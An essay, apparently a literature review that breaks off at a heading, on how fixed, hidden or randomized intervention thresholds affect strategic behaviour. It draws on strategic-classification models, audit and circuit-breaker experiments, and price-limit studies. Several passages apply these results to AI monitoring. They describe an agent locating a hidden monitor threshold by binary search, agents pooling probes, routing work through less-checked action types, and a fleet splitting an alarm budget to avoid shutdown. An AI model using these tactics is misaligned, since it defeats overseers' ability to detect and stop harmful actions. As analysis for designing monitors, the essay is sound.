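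In one of Braverman and Garg's examples, half the applicants have a feature value of 1 and are unqualified, and half have a value of 2 and are qualified. Acceptance adds 1 to an applicant's payoff, and faking a 2 subtracts 0.5. If the decision-maker accepts only 2s, every unqualified applicant fakes one, and the rule classifies only half the applicants correctly. If the decision-maker instead accepts every 2 and accepts each 1 with probability 0.5, faking raises the chance of acceptance by only 0.5. Unqualified applicants then have no net gain from faking, so nobody fakes. This rule classifies all the qualified applicants and half the unqualified ones correctly, so its accuracy is 75 percent.

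Randomizing isn't always necessary. In another of Braverman and Garg's examples, features run from 1 to 100, people with 50 or more are qualified, and raising one's feature by a point takes effort equal to a third of the value of acceptance. Raising the bar to 52 sorts everyone correctly, because a person at 49 would need effort equal to the full value of acceptance to reach it. But qualified people at 50 and 51 then have to put effort into gaming the rule. Braverman and Garg therefore also define efficiency, which is accuracy minus the effort that qualified people waste. They prove that some rule with maximum efficiency gives no one a reason to hide their true feature. Under such a rule, the chance of acceptance never rises more between two values than the effort of moving from one to the other, measured as a fraction of the value of acceptance.

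Once everybody is honest, however, the decision-maker would do better by switching to a sharp cutoff. Braverman and Garg show that this is true of every random rule that is more accurate than the best fixed one. Their results assume a single feature, costs that don't fall when a person moves in several small steps, and gaming that doesn't change a person's real qualifications. A binding promise to keep the random rule solves the problem, though a law requiring identical results for people with identical records may forbid such a rule. Noise in the features can provide some of the same benefit. Braverman and Garg give an example in which a fixed cutoff is more accurate when the decision-maker sees only a blurred version of each feature, and they argue that institutions can more easily commit to receiving less information than to ignoring information they have.

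Dritsoula, Loiseau and Musacchio (2016), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Adversarial Classification*, found conditions under which a defender will keep randomizing without having committed to it. An attacker and a defender choose at the same time, while ordinary users behave randomly, with a distribution that both sides know. In most cases neither side can settle on one fixed choice, because the attacker could evade a predictable defender and the defender could easily detect a predictable attacker. In equilibrium, the defender randomizes among several thresholds, and the attacker randomizes among several attacks, largely in proportion to how often ordinary users do the same things. The false alarms and the detections then balance, so the defender gains nothing by ceasing to randomize.

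They also worked out what the trigger variable should be. The defender can limit itself to thresholds on R, the attacker's reward from an attack, even if it observes many other features. With 10 possible attacks, this reduces the number of rules to consider from 1,024 to 11. For the attacker to be indifferent between two attacks v₁ and v₂ that it uses, the difference in reward has to equal the difference in expected punishment:

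R(v₂) − R(v₁) = c × (π(v₂) − π(v₁))

Here c is the loss from detection and π is the probability of detection. If c is 60, an attack worth 3 more than another has to carry a detection risk 5 percentage points higher. A threshold drawn uniformly from a range 60 points wide produces this difference in risk.

This equation assumes that the attacker keeps the reward even after detection. Dritsoula and colleagues think this fits malicious apps, which have already made money by the time an app store removes them, but not spam, which earns nothing if the filter stops it. If the agent in the worked example kept its gain after detection and still lost only 20, it would ignore the threshold of 60 and commit an act of severity 100, for a net gain of 80. The model also assumes one type of attacker, a single encounter, and a loss from detection that is the same for every attack. A tax fine that grows with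 the amount of unreported income violates the last assumption.

### Learning a hidden threshold

An overseer could instead keep the threshold fixed at 60 and tell nobody. An agent that can see which of its acts get through can find the threshold by repeatedly halving the range. Suppose severities are whole numbers. The agent tries 50, which gets through, then 75 and 62, which do not. It then tries 56 and 59, which get through, and 60, which the monitor stops. The agent lost 60 on the three failures and gained 165 on the three successes. After these six tries it knows the exact threshold and can choose 59 every time.

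A monitor that shuts down an agent after its first failure would prevent this search, unless agents can share what they learn. If they can, six agents with one try each would learn as much as one agent with six tries. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (Ghalme, Nair and colleagues, 2021) mentions a German project that collected volunteers' data to reverse-engineer the secret formula of SCHUFA, the national credit-scoring company. It also quotes Hardt and colleagues, whose 2016 paper founded much of this field: "Secrecy is not a robust solution to the problem."

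An agent can't find the threshold this way if a new one is drawn each time. If an act of severity 60 succeeds against a threshold drawn from 40 to 80, the agent learns only that this draw was above 60, and the same act has a 50 percent chance of failing next time. After many tries the agent could work out the range, but the calculation of its best choice already assumed that it knew the range. Drawing a new threshold only once a month gives the overseer less protection, because the agent can use six tries early in the month to learn how far it can safely go for the rest of it.

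Geary and Gouk (2025), in *Strategic Classification with Randomised Classifiers*, compared hiding one fixed rule with openly randomizing, for rules that use many features. Hiding the rule could work better when people acted alone, but it lost that advantage once they pooled a few observations. Randomization still helped after they pooled them.

They also examined why randomizing works. In their model, a person gains 2 by turning a rejection into an acceptance, and the decision-maker picks one of two known rules at random for each case. Someone who can satisfy either rule but not both fails half the time. If satisfying one rule costs between 1 and 2, the person gives up, because a 50 percent chance of gaining 2 is worth only 1. A person who already passes one rule may settle for that instead of changing to pass both.

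These effects help only if they fall mainly on people who should be rejected, because they can also discourage deserving applicants. In one synthetic example, unqualified people sit in the middle of a scale with qualified people on both sides. The best fixed cutoff gets 61 percent of cases wrong, and an even mixture of two cutoffs gets 50 percent wrong. The best random rule can never do worse than the best fixed one, because always using the same rule is one of the options. In tests on three data sets, mixtures of two decision trees did better than the best single tree when gaming was neither very easy nor very hard, and adding a third tree improved results only slightly.

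### What hiding a rule can cost

If people don't know a rule, the overseer also knows less about how they will respond to it. Ghalme and colleagues measure the resulting harm as the "price of opacity", which is the error rate when people have to guess the rule minus the error rate when they know it.

A bank, for example, wants to lend to everyone with a true score of 55 or more. Applicants can add up to 5 points by tricks such as opening extra credit cards, so the bank requires 60. If it publishes this number, everyone from 55 to 59 moves up to 60 and gets a loan, nobody below 55 can reach it, and the bank makes no mistakes. If the bank hides the number and applicants believe it is 59, those from 55 to 58 move up only to 59, those already at 59 do nothing, and the bank turns all of them down. With 100 applicants at each score, the bank rejects 500 good borrowers because their guess was off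 by one point.

Ghalme and colleagues call the people whose results change in this way the enlargement set. It can be much larger than the group on whom the true and guessed rules disagree, because people gaming a rule stop right at its edge, where a small error in their guess is most likely to change the result. The paper's definitions imply that hiding the rule must increase errors if the enlargement set's share of the population is more than twice the error rate under the public rule. When the set is smaller, hiding the rule can reduce errors, since people's wrong guesses may happen to cancel the bank's mistakes. The result assumes that the bank chooses its rule as if applicants knew it. A bank that could predict their guesses would choose a different rule. In experiments with loan data, hiding the rule did the most harm to applicants with few social connections, who had less information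 to guess from.

The agent in the worked example differs from these borrowers because both of its possible mistakes about the threshold help the overseer. If it believes a threshold of 60 is at 50, it holds back more than it needs to, and if it believes the threshold is at 70, the monitor catches it. Hiding a threshold does harm mainly when some people or agents should pass and need to know how. An honest agent, for example, may want to make a useful repair without setting off the monitor.

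*Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* (2025) considers people who know only past versions of a changing rule, as when universities publish last year's admission cutoffs. If people respond to a weighted average of past rules, the decision-maker may make more mistakes than if it announced each new rule. The guaranteed limit on mistakes can grow by a factor of 1/(1 − γ), where γ measures how long people remember old rules, so the factor is 10 when γ is 0.9. This limit is for the worst case, and the typical number of mistakes could be much smaller.

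An overseer can also reveal part of a rule. In *Bayesian Strategic Classification* (2024), people hold the same beliefs about which rule is in use, and the overseer can release true but incomplete information about it. This can improve accuracy if it helps qualified people pass without telling unqualified people enough to pass too.

### Uncertainty about what will count

The idea that vagueness helps overseers influence how people divide their effort is old. *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision* (Ederer, Holden and Meyer, 2018) traces it to Jeremy Bentham, who argued in 1830 that candidates for the civil service would study everything if they couldn't know what the examination would cover.

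In Ederer and colleagues' model, an employer wants an employee to do two tasks but doesn't know which one the employee finds easier. Suppose each employee finds the harder task 1.2 times as hard as the easier one. To get someone who prefers task 1 to do both, the employer has to pay 1.2 times as much for task 2 as for task 1. But an employee who prefers task 2 will take that contract and do only task 2. They prove that no menu of openly stated contracts can get both types of employee to work on both tasks if pay rises in proportion to measured performance.

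The employer can instead toss a coin after the work is done to decide which task earns the higher rate. An employee who dislikes risk will then do some of each, as a form of insurance. But the employer has to pay extra to make up for the risk, so a random scheme is worse than an open one if the employee has no private information, is too relaxed about risk, or does work for which balance matters little. Ederer and colleagues identify three settings in which the best random scheme wins:

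- The employee has only a slight preference between the tasks.
- The employee strongly dislikes risk, and measurements of performance are accurate.
- Errors in measuring the two tasks are small or closely correlated, so spreading pay across both tasks would not have reduced the employee's risk much anyway.

The agent in the worked example is careful even without disliking risk, because if caught it loses both the gain and another 20. An agent that disliked risk would be more careful still, and would choose something below 35 when the threshold is drawn from 30 to 90.

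### Announcing where the checks will be

An overseer with too few inspectors to check everything can either spread a small risk of inspection over everyone or announce a large risk for a few. Lazear (2006), in *Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test*, found that the better choice depends on how hard it is for people to do what the overseer wants.

Suppose police can watch 10 miles of a 100-mile road, and the fine for speeding is $200. If drivers don't know which miles are watched, the expected fine for speeding is $20 a mile. Drivers who gain $10 a mile from speeding will slow down on the whole road, but would speed on the other 90 miles if they knew where the police were. Drivers who gain $50 a mile will speed everywhere if the police hide, but will slow down on the 10 watched miles if the police announce them. Lazear applied the same reasoning to school tests and concluded that students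 who find learning very hard should know exactly what a test requires. The argument assumes that the overseer can't check everything.

Eeckhout, Persico and Todd (2010), in *A Theory of Optimal Random Crackdowns*, showed that announced checks can deter more crime than random ones, even when the people checked are otherwise like those who aren't. In their example, half of 100 citizens would never commit a crime, and the other half would commit one unless they were certain the police would catch them. The police can check 50 people. If they pick them at random, everyone faces a 50 percent risk, which deters nobody, so there are 50 crimes. If they announce that they will check all 50 people with brown eyes and nobody with blue eyes, only the 25 crime-prone people with blue eyes commit crimes.

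The result reverses if a smaller risk is enough. Suppose a 40 percent chance of a check would deter the crime-prone half. Random checks of 50 people then prevent every crime, while the crackdown still leaves 25. More generally, let p be the chance of a check, T the penalty, and F(x) the share of people who would gain at most x from a crime. The share who commit one is

1 − F(pT)

If each increase in p, the probability of being checked, deters fewer people than the one before, the police should check everyone equally. Crackdowns can help if, over some range of p, each increase deters more people than the one before, and the police have enough resources to reach that range but not enough to get past it. Eeckhout and colleagues also prove that the police almost never need more than two levels of checking.

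These results require that people know which group they are in and cannot change groups. If brown-eyed citizens could put on blue contact lenses, the crackdown would protect nobody. An AI agent that knew its monitor closely checked only certain kinds of action might find it easy to do the same work through another kind.

Police in the Belgian province of Eastern Flanders, where Eeckhout and colleagues got their data, announced which section of highway they would monitor and in which six-hour period. But they generally hid the radar machine, so that drivers could not slow down beside it and then speed up again.

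## Laboratory experiments with halts, audits and uncertain thresholds

Laboratory experiments allow the same comparison as models, with and without a rule, but real people make the decisions.

### Trading when the market may close

Ackert, Church and Jayaraman (1999), in *An Experimental Study of Circuit Breakers*, ran nine markets with eight traders each, nearly all master's students who had studied finance. The students traded certificates that paid an average of $5 in each of three periods, so a certificate was worth about $15 at the start. In the second period, two of the eight traders received private information about the coming payments. Three markets had no halt rule. In three others, a large price move could suspend trading for 30 seconds, and in the last three it could close the market for the rest of the three-minute period.

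The traders knew how the trigger worked. In the first period, a trade more than 5 percent above or below $15 had a 50 percent chance of stopping the market, and the chance rose to 90 percent at 10 percent or more. An experimenter drew a card to decide, so the rule was closer to a randomized threshold than to the fixed percentages of the US market-wide halt.

| Rule | Average time open per period | Trades per period | Trades per minute, averaged over periods | Total trades divided by total minutes open |
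|---|---|---|---|---|
| No halt | 180 seconds | 5.54 | 1.85 | 1.85 |
| 30-second halt | 160 seconds | 4.93 | 1.87 | 1.85 |
| Closure | 88 seconds | 2.78 | 2.56 | 1.90 |

Ackert and colleagues calculated a trading speed for each period and averaged the speeds. By this measure, trading was about 39 percent faster under the closure rule than with no rule, a statistically significant difference. They concluded that the threat of closure makes people trade sooner, as Subrahmanyam's model predicts.

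The last column of the table casts doubt on this. Averaging the speeds gives too much weight to periods that closed almost at once. If a single trade after 10 seconds closes the market, that period has a speed of 6 trades a minute, and it gets the same weight in the average as a three-minute period with 6 trades. Because a trade is what closes the market, early trades produce short periods with high speeds even if nobody is hurrying. Dividing all the trades by all the time the markets were open avoids this problem, and the difference between closure and no rule shrinks to about 3 percent.

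Two other findings support the original conclusion. Ackert and colleagues got the same result when they counted only the trades before the first halt, which makes the comparison between closures and 30-second halts fairer. In a questionnaire, traders who faced a closure often wrote that they had hurried, including one who "tried to get that first trade in ASAP." Nobody who faced only a 30-second halt reported trading earlier because of it.

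Some traders therefore probably did rush, but the measured speeds are averages over whole periods, so they do not show whether traders rushed more as the price neared a trigger. Prices strayed no further from the certificates' value under either halt rule than without one, so there was no sign of a magnet effect on prices. Ackert's later review for the British Government Office for Science, *The impact of circuit breakers on market outcomes*, nonetheless describes the faster trading as consistent with the magnet effect.

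*Circuit Breakers with Uncertainty about the Presence of Informed Agents* (Ackert, Church and Jayaraman, 2002) studied markets in which traders did not know whether anyone had private information. Like the same team's earlier experiment, it used nine markets and 72 traders. It found no significant effect of either halt rule on trading speed. Total trades divided by total time open was about 2.1 a minute under both halt rules and 2.2 with no rule.

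Prices, however, were often wrong in the markets with temporary halts. When nobody had private information, a certificate was worth $5 on average, so any large move away from $5 was a mistake. In the later periods, 52 percent of trades in the markets with temporary halts were at least 10 percent away from $5, compared with 11 percent under the closure rule and 5 percent with no rule. Ackert and colleagues suggest that a pause gave traders time to convince themselves that somebody else knew something. But there were only three markets of each kind, and traders in the same market influence one another, so one or two odd markets could account for much of the difference.

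### A market prone to runs

In *Dynamic Runs and Circuit Breakers*, Magnani and Munro (2018) gave traders a stronger reason to sell before others did. Eighty undergraduates played 55 short rounds in groups of four. Each player started a round with one asset and decided only when, if ever, to sell it. The first seller got 8 points, the second 6, the third 4 and the last 2. Each round ended at a random moment, after 32 seconds on average. Half the time, everyone still holding an asset then received 20 points. Otherwise, they had to sell at the remaining prices.

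Every four seconds, the players saw a signal about which ending was coming. The signal was right 67.5 percent of the time in some sessions and 53 percent in others. The group would earn most if everyone held on, but a player who expects a forced sale wants to get out first. Magnani and Munro calculated that the first sale should come when the chance of a forced sale reaches 67 to 80 percent. Without a halt rule, the first player sold when that chance was about 58 percent with the better signals and 52 percent with the poorer ones.

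In the sessions with a circuit breaker, if a second player tried to sell within three seconds of the first, the sale was blocked and the market froze for 10 seconds. With poor signals, this rule brought the first sale forward by about 3 seconds. With better signals, the first sale came only 0.6 seconds earlier, which could easily be chance. When Magnani and Munro looked only at the second half of the rounds, after the players had gained experience, they found no significant effect on timing. The rule also did not significantly change how likely a forced sale was, given the signals so far, at the moment the first player sold.

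The freeze encouraged early selling, but it also gave players time to see two or three more signals. With the better signals, this helped some of them decide to hold on, and the group's earnings rose by 6.7 percent of the maximum possible. With poor signals, earnings fell by 5.6 percent of the maximum, though this loss was smaller and no longer statistically significant in the later rounds.

These results show how players anticipate a halt, not whether they sell faster when one is close. Magnani and Munro tested the timing of the first sale, but the market was one sale away from a freeze only after that sale. The other players then had a reason to wait, because after three seconds they could sell without causing a freeze, and a reason to hurry, because they might get a lower price if another player sold in the meantime.

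### Declaring income under a known cutoff

In tax experiments, each subject controls the trigger variable. Subjects receive an income, choose how much of it to declare, and pay tax on that amount. An audit uncovers any income they hid, and they pay a penalty. Alm, Cronshaw and McKee (1993) compared random audits with several rules that used subjects' behavior to decide whom to audit. One was a cutoff rule, under which anyone who declared less than a set amount was certain to be audited.

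In *Explaining Tax Compliance*, Alm (1996) reports that subjects declared an average of 27.7 percent of their income when the chance of a random audit was 5 percent, and 34.3 percent when it was 30 percent. Under the cutoff rule they declared 80.8 percent. Two rules that punished a detected lie with audits of past or future declarations produced 55.9 and 51.6 percent. The cutoff rule worked best, but it also required many audits. In a 1991 experiment, Collins and Plumlee compared random audits with audits based on declared income, and with audits that also used an estimate of true income. Tan and Yim (2011), in *Can Strategic Uncertainty Help Deter Tax Evasion?*, report that Collins and Plumlee also found a cutoff rule to be the most effective.

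An average of 80.8 percent cannot show whether people gathered at the threshold. Suppose the threshold is $8, and three subjects have incomes of $6, $10 and $12. The first cannot avoid an audit and so declares the full $6. The other two can avoid one by declaring exactly $8 each. Together the three declare $22 of their $28, or 79 percent, even though both high earners hide income and only the honest subject is audited. If each had declared 79 percent of their own income, the average would be the same but there would be no bunching. Tan and Yim note that theoretical models predict that high earners will declare exactly the threshold amount. The averages in these experiments are consistent with that prediction but do not test it.

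Under random audits, subjects declared more income than they would have if they cared only about average earnings. The tax rate was 30 percent, and someone caught hiding a dollar paid 60 cents instead of 30, so hiding income raised average earnings whenever the chance of an audit was below 50 percent. A subject who cared only about average earnings would therefore have declared nothing at an audit rate of either 5 or 30 percent. Alm thinks that many people give small probabilities too much weight. If so, a small random risk deters people more than it would deter an agent that calculates the odds correctly.

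### A published number of audits

A tax office can also announce how many audits it will carry out without telling anyone their own risk of being audited. Tan and Yim tested this on 192 students in groups of eight. In each of 30 periods, a student received either €25 or €10 and reported one of these two amounts. The tax was €12.50 on a high report and €2.50 on a low one. The computer audited only low reports, and a student caught cheating paid the missing €10 plus a €10 fine. Because students could report only two amounts, they could not choose one just above or below a threshold, so the experiment tests deterrence rather than bunching.

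In some groups, every low report had a 40 percent chance of being audited. In the others, the computer audited at most two low reports per group, so the risk of an audit depended on how many people filed them. When half the incomes were high, high earners cheated about as often under the fixed chance (61 percent of the time) as under the cap (57 percent). When 90 percent of incomes were high, cheating under the cap fell to 34 percent, and to 26 percent in the last ten periods.

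Tan and Yim attribute this effect to uncertainty about what other people would do. If every high earner cheats, all eight reports in the group are low and each has only a 25 percent chance of an audit. A cheater then earns €17.50 on average, compared with €12.50 for honesty. A lone cheater in a group of mostly honest high earners is almost certain to be audited and earns about €3.60. Cheating therefore pays only if enough others also cheat, and the students could not agree beforehand to do so.

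But the change also left cheaters with fewer genuine low earners to hide among, which raised their chance of an audit from roughly 32 percent to roughly 58 percent, given how often the students cheated. Cheating loses money on average once that chance passes 50 percent. The experiment therefore cannot separate the effect of not knowing the risk from the effect of facing a larger one.

Telling people their exact audit risk can lower overall compliance. In *Audit Certainty, Audit Productivity, and Taxpayer Compliance*, Alm and McKee told some subjects in advance that they would be audited and others that they would not. The first group declared more, the second declared less, and total compliance fell. By contrast, Eeckhout and colleagues' example showed that an announced crackdown can work.

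Subjects can also learn a rule that nobody has explained to them. *Tax compliance after an audit* (2022) reports that when declaring more income reduced the risk of an audit, subjects learned this and declared more after an audit. When the risk did not depend on what they declared, an audit made them think another one was less likely.

### A danger that the whole group shares

In the examples so far, uncertainty about intervention mostly made people more careful. In 2012, the economists Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg reported the opposite effect in laboratory games modeled on climate negotiations. Members of a group could each give up money to keep the group from crossing a dangerous threshold, and everybody lost if it crossed. Groups that knew where the threshold was usually cooperated to avoid it, even when they did not know how much damage crossing it would do. When its location was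 uncertain, cooperation collapsed. In a 2014 follow-up, they found that a little uncertainty often left cooperation intact, while a lot destroyed it.

For example, ten people can each contribute up to $10, and each will lose $15 unless the total reaches a threshold. If everyone knows that the threshold is $50 and that the others are each giving $5, each person has a good reason to give $5 too, because it prevents a certain loss of $15.

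Now suppose the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere from $0 to $100. An extra dollar from one person lowers the chance of disaster by 1 percentage point, which is worth 15 cents to the giver and $1.50 to the group. The group would do best if everyone gave $10, but each member does best by giving nothing, so they all lose $15. If the range is narrow, say from $48 to $52, a dollar within it lowers the risk by 25 percentage points and is worth $3.75 to the giver, so cooperation can hold. In this example, it breaks down once the range is wider than $15.

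Most of the benefit of one person's caution goes to other people. If a single owner held all ten shares of the risk, each extra dollar would be worth the full $1.50 to the owner, who would pay the whole $100 to be safe. An agent that controls its own trigger variable and bears the whole penalty is in the same position. Uncertainty gives it a reason to leave a margin, as with the monitor with a random threshold, because nobody else can provide one.

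Whether publishing a threshold helps also depends on the overseer's aims. In the climate games, the threshold marks real damage that everyone wants to avoid, so publishing it helps the group. Tan and Yim's cheaters also faced a coordination problem, but their failure to solve it helped the tax office. A fleet of AI agents that would all be shut down after a certain total number of alarms resembles both cases. If the agents knew the total, they could divide it among themselves and stop just short. Otherwise, each might leave caution to the others, making a shutdown more likely. Whether that shutdown is a good result depends on whether the alarms came from harmful actions or useful work.

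### Small stakes and student subjects

Participants in these experiments played for small amounts of real money. Magnani and Munro paid $1 for every 55 points, so earning the 20 points for a good ending instead of the 8 points for selling first was worth an extra 22 cents. Tan and Yim's students could gain or lose €10 by cheating, but only one of the 30 periods counted toward their pay. Ackert and colleagues' traders earned about $30 for two hours.

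Small stakes limit the market experiments most. In Chen and colleagues' model, the magnet effect comes from investors who have borrowed money and could be ruined while the market is closed. Traders in the laboratory could not sell short, and the worst they could do was earn a low hourly wage. Little rushing under these conditions is weak evidence about how an investor would behave when a broker is about to demand more cash.

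Alm cites evidence that students respond to experimental incentives much as other people do, but concedes that a laboratory cannot reproduce a prison sentence or the shame of being caught. Both would make real taxpayers more careful. Professional tax advisers, however, have far more practice at finding the limits of a rule than students who work with it for an hour. With a 40 percent audit risk, Tan and Yim's high earners could expect €14.50 from cheating and €12.50 from honesty, so anyone indifferent to risk and to lying would have cheated every time. These students told the truth 39 percent of the time, perhaps because some disliked the risk and others disliked lying.

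## Price records from daily limits and single-stock halts

Daily price limits give researchers many cases to study. *Statistical Properties and Pre-hit Dynamics of Price Limit Hits* (Wan, Xie and colleagues, 2015) counts 62,346 cases of a stock reaching its upper daily limit and 44,216 of a stock reaching its lower one in mainland China alone between 2000 and 2011. These traders had much more at stake than students in a laboratory, but the usual way of analyzing their price records can suggest a magnet effect where there is none.

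### Why prices seem to speed up toward a limit

Suppose a price moves up or down by one cent every minute on the toss of a fair coin, and there is a limit well above it that nobody knows about. A researcher collects every case in which the price reached the limit and looks at the moves before it first got there. The last move was always up. The move before that was up too, because a price that had just fallen to one cent below the limit would already have been at the limit. About three quarters of the two moves before those were up, but half an hour before the price reached the limit, fewer than 60 percent were. The price therefore seems to speed up as it nears the limit, although the coin was fair throughout.

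When a researcher leaves out the prices that approached a limit and turned back, even a price that moves at random appears to speed up as it nears the limit. Its average distance from the limit shrinks with the square root of the time left before it gets there. Over the last half hour, it therefore covers, on average, 32 percent of the distance in the final 10 percent of the time (three minutes).

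Real prices can also speed up for other reasons. The news behind a large move may still be spreading, and some traders buy whatever has just risen and sell whatever has just fallen. This momentum trading would push the price onward with or without a limit.

Researchers can't observe the same day without the limit, so they compare it with earlier periods that had no limit, with other markets, or with cases where prices reached an imaginary limit that they applied to the price record. Sifat and Mohamad warn that studies with imaginary limits usually have low statistical power, so they can easily miss a real effect. Whichever comparison they use, researchers have to select cases with and without the real limit in the same way.

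### Korea's limits and an imaginary one

*An Anatomy of the Magnet Effect* (Du, Liu and Rhee, 2005) studied 385 stocks on the Korea Stock Exchange from September 1998 to March 1999. The daily price limit was 12 percent until early December and 15 percent afterward. The study divided the half hour before a stock hit its limit into ten three-minute intervals and compared trading in each interval with the stock's normal trading.

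Prices, trading volume, volatility and orders all accelerated. Traders also used more market orders, which trade at whatever price is available. Before rises to the 12 percent limit, the volume of market buy orders rose from 0.39 standard deviations above normal in the first interval to 3.34 in the last. Greater use of market orders is more direct evidence of haste than a price movement, though momentum traders can be in a hurry too.

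Du and colleagues checked the same stocks at the same time of day on the latest day without a limit hit, and found no acceleration. This comparison is weak evidence because the stocks were not making large moves on those days. In a better check, they treated the old 12 percent limit as an imaginary limit after the real one had widened to 15 percent, and looked at how prices approached it on their way to the new limit. Prices accelerated toward the imaginary limit, but less than toward a real one. On their measure, the acceleration of rising prices was 0.021 at the imaginary limit and 0.038 at the real 15 percent limit. They attributed the difference to the magnet effect.

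However, this measure doubles if a price moves twice as far in every interval, even if the pattern of its approach stays the same. The share of the half hour's approach that falls in the last three minutes would not change, and it can be calculated from the average movements that Du and colleagues report.

| Approach | Share covered in the last three minutes |
|---|---|
| Random price with no pull | 32% |
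| Rise to the imaginary 12% limit | 32% |
| Fall to the imaginary 12% limit | 32% |
| Rise to the real 12% limit | 36% |
| Rise to the real 15% limit | 31% |
| Fall to the real 12% limit | 50% |
| Fall to the real 15% limit | 39% |

Rises to a real limit look much like the random price, but falls differ, especially under the 12 percent limit, where half of the approach came in the last three minutes. This fits shareholders rushing to sell before they are locked in. However, the 12 percent group contains only 300 falls, and sudden bad news that carried a stock to its limit within three minutes would produce the same pattern.

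Du and colleagues ran the same test on 587 stocks on Nasdaq, a US exchange that had no price limits at the time. Prices there also accelerated toward imaginary limits at 12 and 15 percent, so acceleration alone is not evidence of a magnet effect. They pointed out that acceleration in Korea was stronger under the narrower limit, as one would expect if traders feared it more, but did not differ significantly between the two marks on Nasdaq. This supports a magnet effect in Korea, although the two Korean limits applied in different periods. Korea's main share index rose 66 percent in the first and 20 percent in the second.

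### Predicting the next move in Taiwan

Researchers can avoid part of the selection problem by predicting a price's next move from its current level, which also includes cases where the price approaches the limit and then turns around. Cho, Russell and colleagues (2003), in *The magnet effect of price limits*, modeled the five-minute returns of 345 stocks on the Taiwan Stock Exchange from January 1998 to March 1999, when the limit was 7 percent. They found a strong tendency for prices to accelerate toward the upper limit and weak evidence of acceleration toward the lower one. The effect remained after they controlled for momentum, and simulated trading strategies indicated that it was large enough to matter economically.

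Hsieh, Kim and Yang (2009), in an article also called *The magnet effect of price limits*, studied individual trades in 439 Taiwanese stocks in 2000. They used a logit model to estimate the probability that the next trade moves the price toward the limit. That probability increased significantly near both limits, even after they accounted for other influences on trading. Because the model tracks the probability as the price approaches a limit, it can also locate where the magnet effect begins, which a researcher who studies a fixed half hour before each limit hit has to assume.

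These results are harder to dismiss than price acceleration before a limit hit, but they come from a market that always had a limit. If Taiwanese momentum was stronger after a 6 percent rise than after a 3 percent rise for reasons unrelated to the limit, the difference could look like a magnet effect in a model.

The stronger pull upward also fits poorly with the theory that traders fear being locked in. A shareholder who cannot sell at the lower limit may lose more money the next day, while someone who cannot buy at the upper limit only misses a possible gain. Fear should therefore pull prices down more strongly than up. *Trading aggression when price limit hits are imminent* (Sifat and Mohamad, 2018), however, found a stronger effect at the lower limit in Malaysia, where the limit is 30 percent. In several cases near the upper limit, traders backed away instead.

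In Korea, Du and colleagues found heavier trading before rises but sharper price acceleration before falls. They pointed out that selling borrowed shares was expensive, so it was easier to trade on an expected rise than on an expected fall. They also suggested that optimistic investors join a rise early but put off selling in a fall until the last few minutes.

Traders also hurry to buy near an upper limit because they expect to profit, not just because they fear being locked in. In Wan and colleagues' Chinese data, a stock that closed at its upper limit opened higher the next day 79 percent of the time. The limit had kept the price below what some buyers would pay, so anyone who bought before the close could expect to sell at a gain. VoxChina's *Daily Price Limits and the Magnet Effect* describes a study of trading accounts on the Shenzhen exchange that examined a more deliberate strategy,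 in which speculators push a stock up to its limit and sell it the next day. Sifat and Mohamad's survey reports that large investors did this.

### Opposite results from the same Chinese exchanges

*Can Price Limits Help When the Price is Falling?* examined transactions on the Shanghai exchange and concluded that a magnet effect exists, because prices approached their limits faster than normal, with more intense trading and larger price swings. In *The cooling-off effect of price limits in the Chinese stock markets*, Wan, Wang and colleagues (2018) adapted the logit model from Taiwan to stocks in Shanghai and Shenzhen and found instead that limits slowed the approach, especially when prices were falling.

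The two studies may disagree partly because measuring price changes per trade can give a different result from measuring them per minute. In rising markets, the average price increase per trade in the 2018 study peaked at 0.098 percent thirteen trades before the upper limit and was down to 0.069 percent at the last trade before it. If trading sped up from 10 to 20 trades a minute over the same stretch, the increase per minute would still have risen from 0.98 percent to 1.38 percent.

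This cannot explain why Hsieh and colleagues, who also counted by trades, found a pull in Taiwan. The 2018 study's logit model used only days on which a stock hit its limit. Selecting those days should make prices appear to speed up, so the selection is unlikely to have caused the slowdown.

The Shanghai exchange abolished its price limits in May 1992 and brought them back in December 1996, at 10 percent for most stocks. *Reconsidering Price Limit Effectiveness* (Kim, Liu and Yang, 2013) compared a period with limits to one without and found no magnet effect. It also found that limits reduced temporary volatility and abnormal trading. The comparison shows how prices behaved when there was no limit to approach, but the differences between the periods may partly reflect other changes in the market, which were likely in a market as young as China's was in the 1990s.

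### Short halts in Spain and the United States

In most of these Asian markets, a stock at its limit may be impossible to buy or sell until the next day. A volatility interruption disrupts trading much less because it is short. According to Sifat and Mohamad's survey, Abad and Pascual (2007) found no magnet effect in Spain, which uses such interruptions. A later comparison of Frankfurt and Madrid also found none.

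US exchanges introduced halts for single stocks in June 2010, after the "flash crash" of May 6, when share prices plunged within minutes. Under the first rule, trading in a stock stopped for five minutes if its price moved 10 percent within five minutes. Brogaard and Roshak compared extreme price movements in the 2,000 largest US stocks before and after the change, using stocks not yet covered by the rule as a control group. Comparing the two groups removes the effect of any market-wide fall in volatility that summer.

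Brogaard and Roshak found smaller extreme movements under the rule and interpreted this as informed traders holding back, as in Subrahmanyam's 1997 model. They also found that prices reacted too little to events, as one would expect if informed traders wait. Their design does not start from halts, so it can detect moves that never happened because traders held back.

SEC staff found something similar under the later rule, Limit Up-Limit Down. Hughes, Ritter and Zhang report in *"Limit Up-Limit Down" Pilot Plan and Extraordinary Transitory Volatility* that large, short-lived price reversals were rarer than before single-stock halts existed. Traders may have become more careful, but the price bands also block trades at extreme prices, which would reduce reversals even if traders' behavior hadn't changed.

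*How Effective are Trading Pauses?* (Hautsch and Horvath, 2017) examines 195 of the 1,513 halts on Nasdaq between June 2010 and June 2014, selected from those with enough trading before and after. It compares them with 1,755 large price movements in the same stocks between January 2009 and May 2010, before the rule. Both groups consist of large movements, so the selection problem affects both.

Volatility was significantly higher in the half hour before a halt than before a comparable price movement without the rule, as the magnet effect predicts. But traders who post standing offers to buy and sell began trading against the price movement before the halt. Hautsch and Horvath argue that the rule protects these traders, because a halt will interrupt the market if the price keeps moving against them. The rule seems to have made some traders act more hastily and others more willing to trade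 against the movement.

The comparison is imperfect because the earlier movements only had to exceed 5 percent in five minutes, whereas a halt required 10 percent under the rule that applied until exchanges began replacing it in April 2013. This difference in size may account for some of the extra volatility before halts, but it would not explain why traders resisted the movement.

### Futures traders who have somewhere else to go

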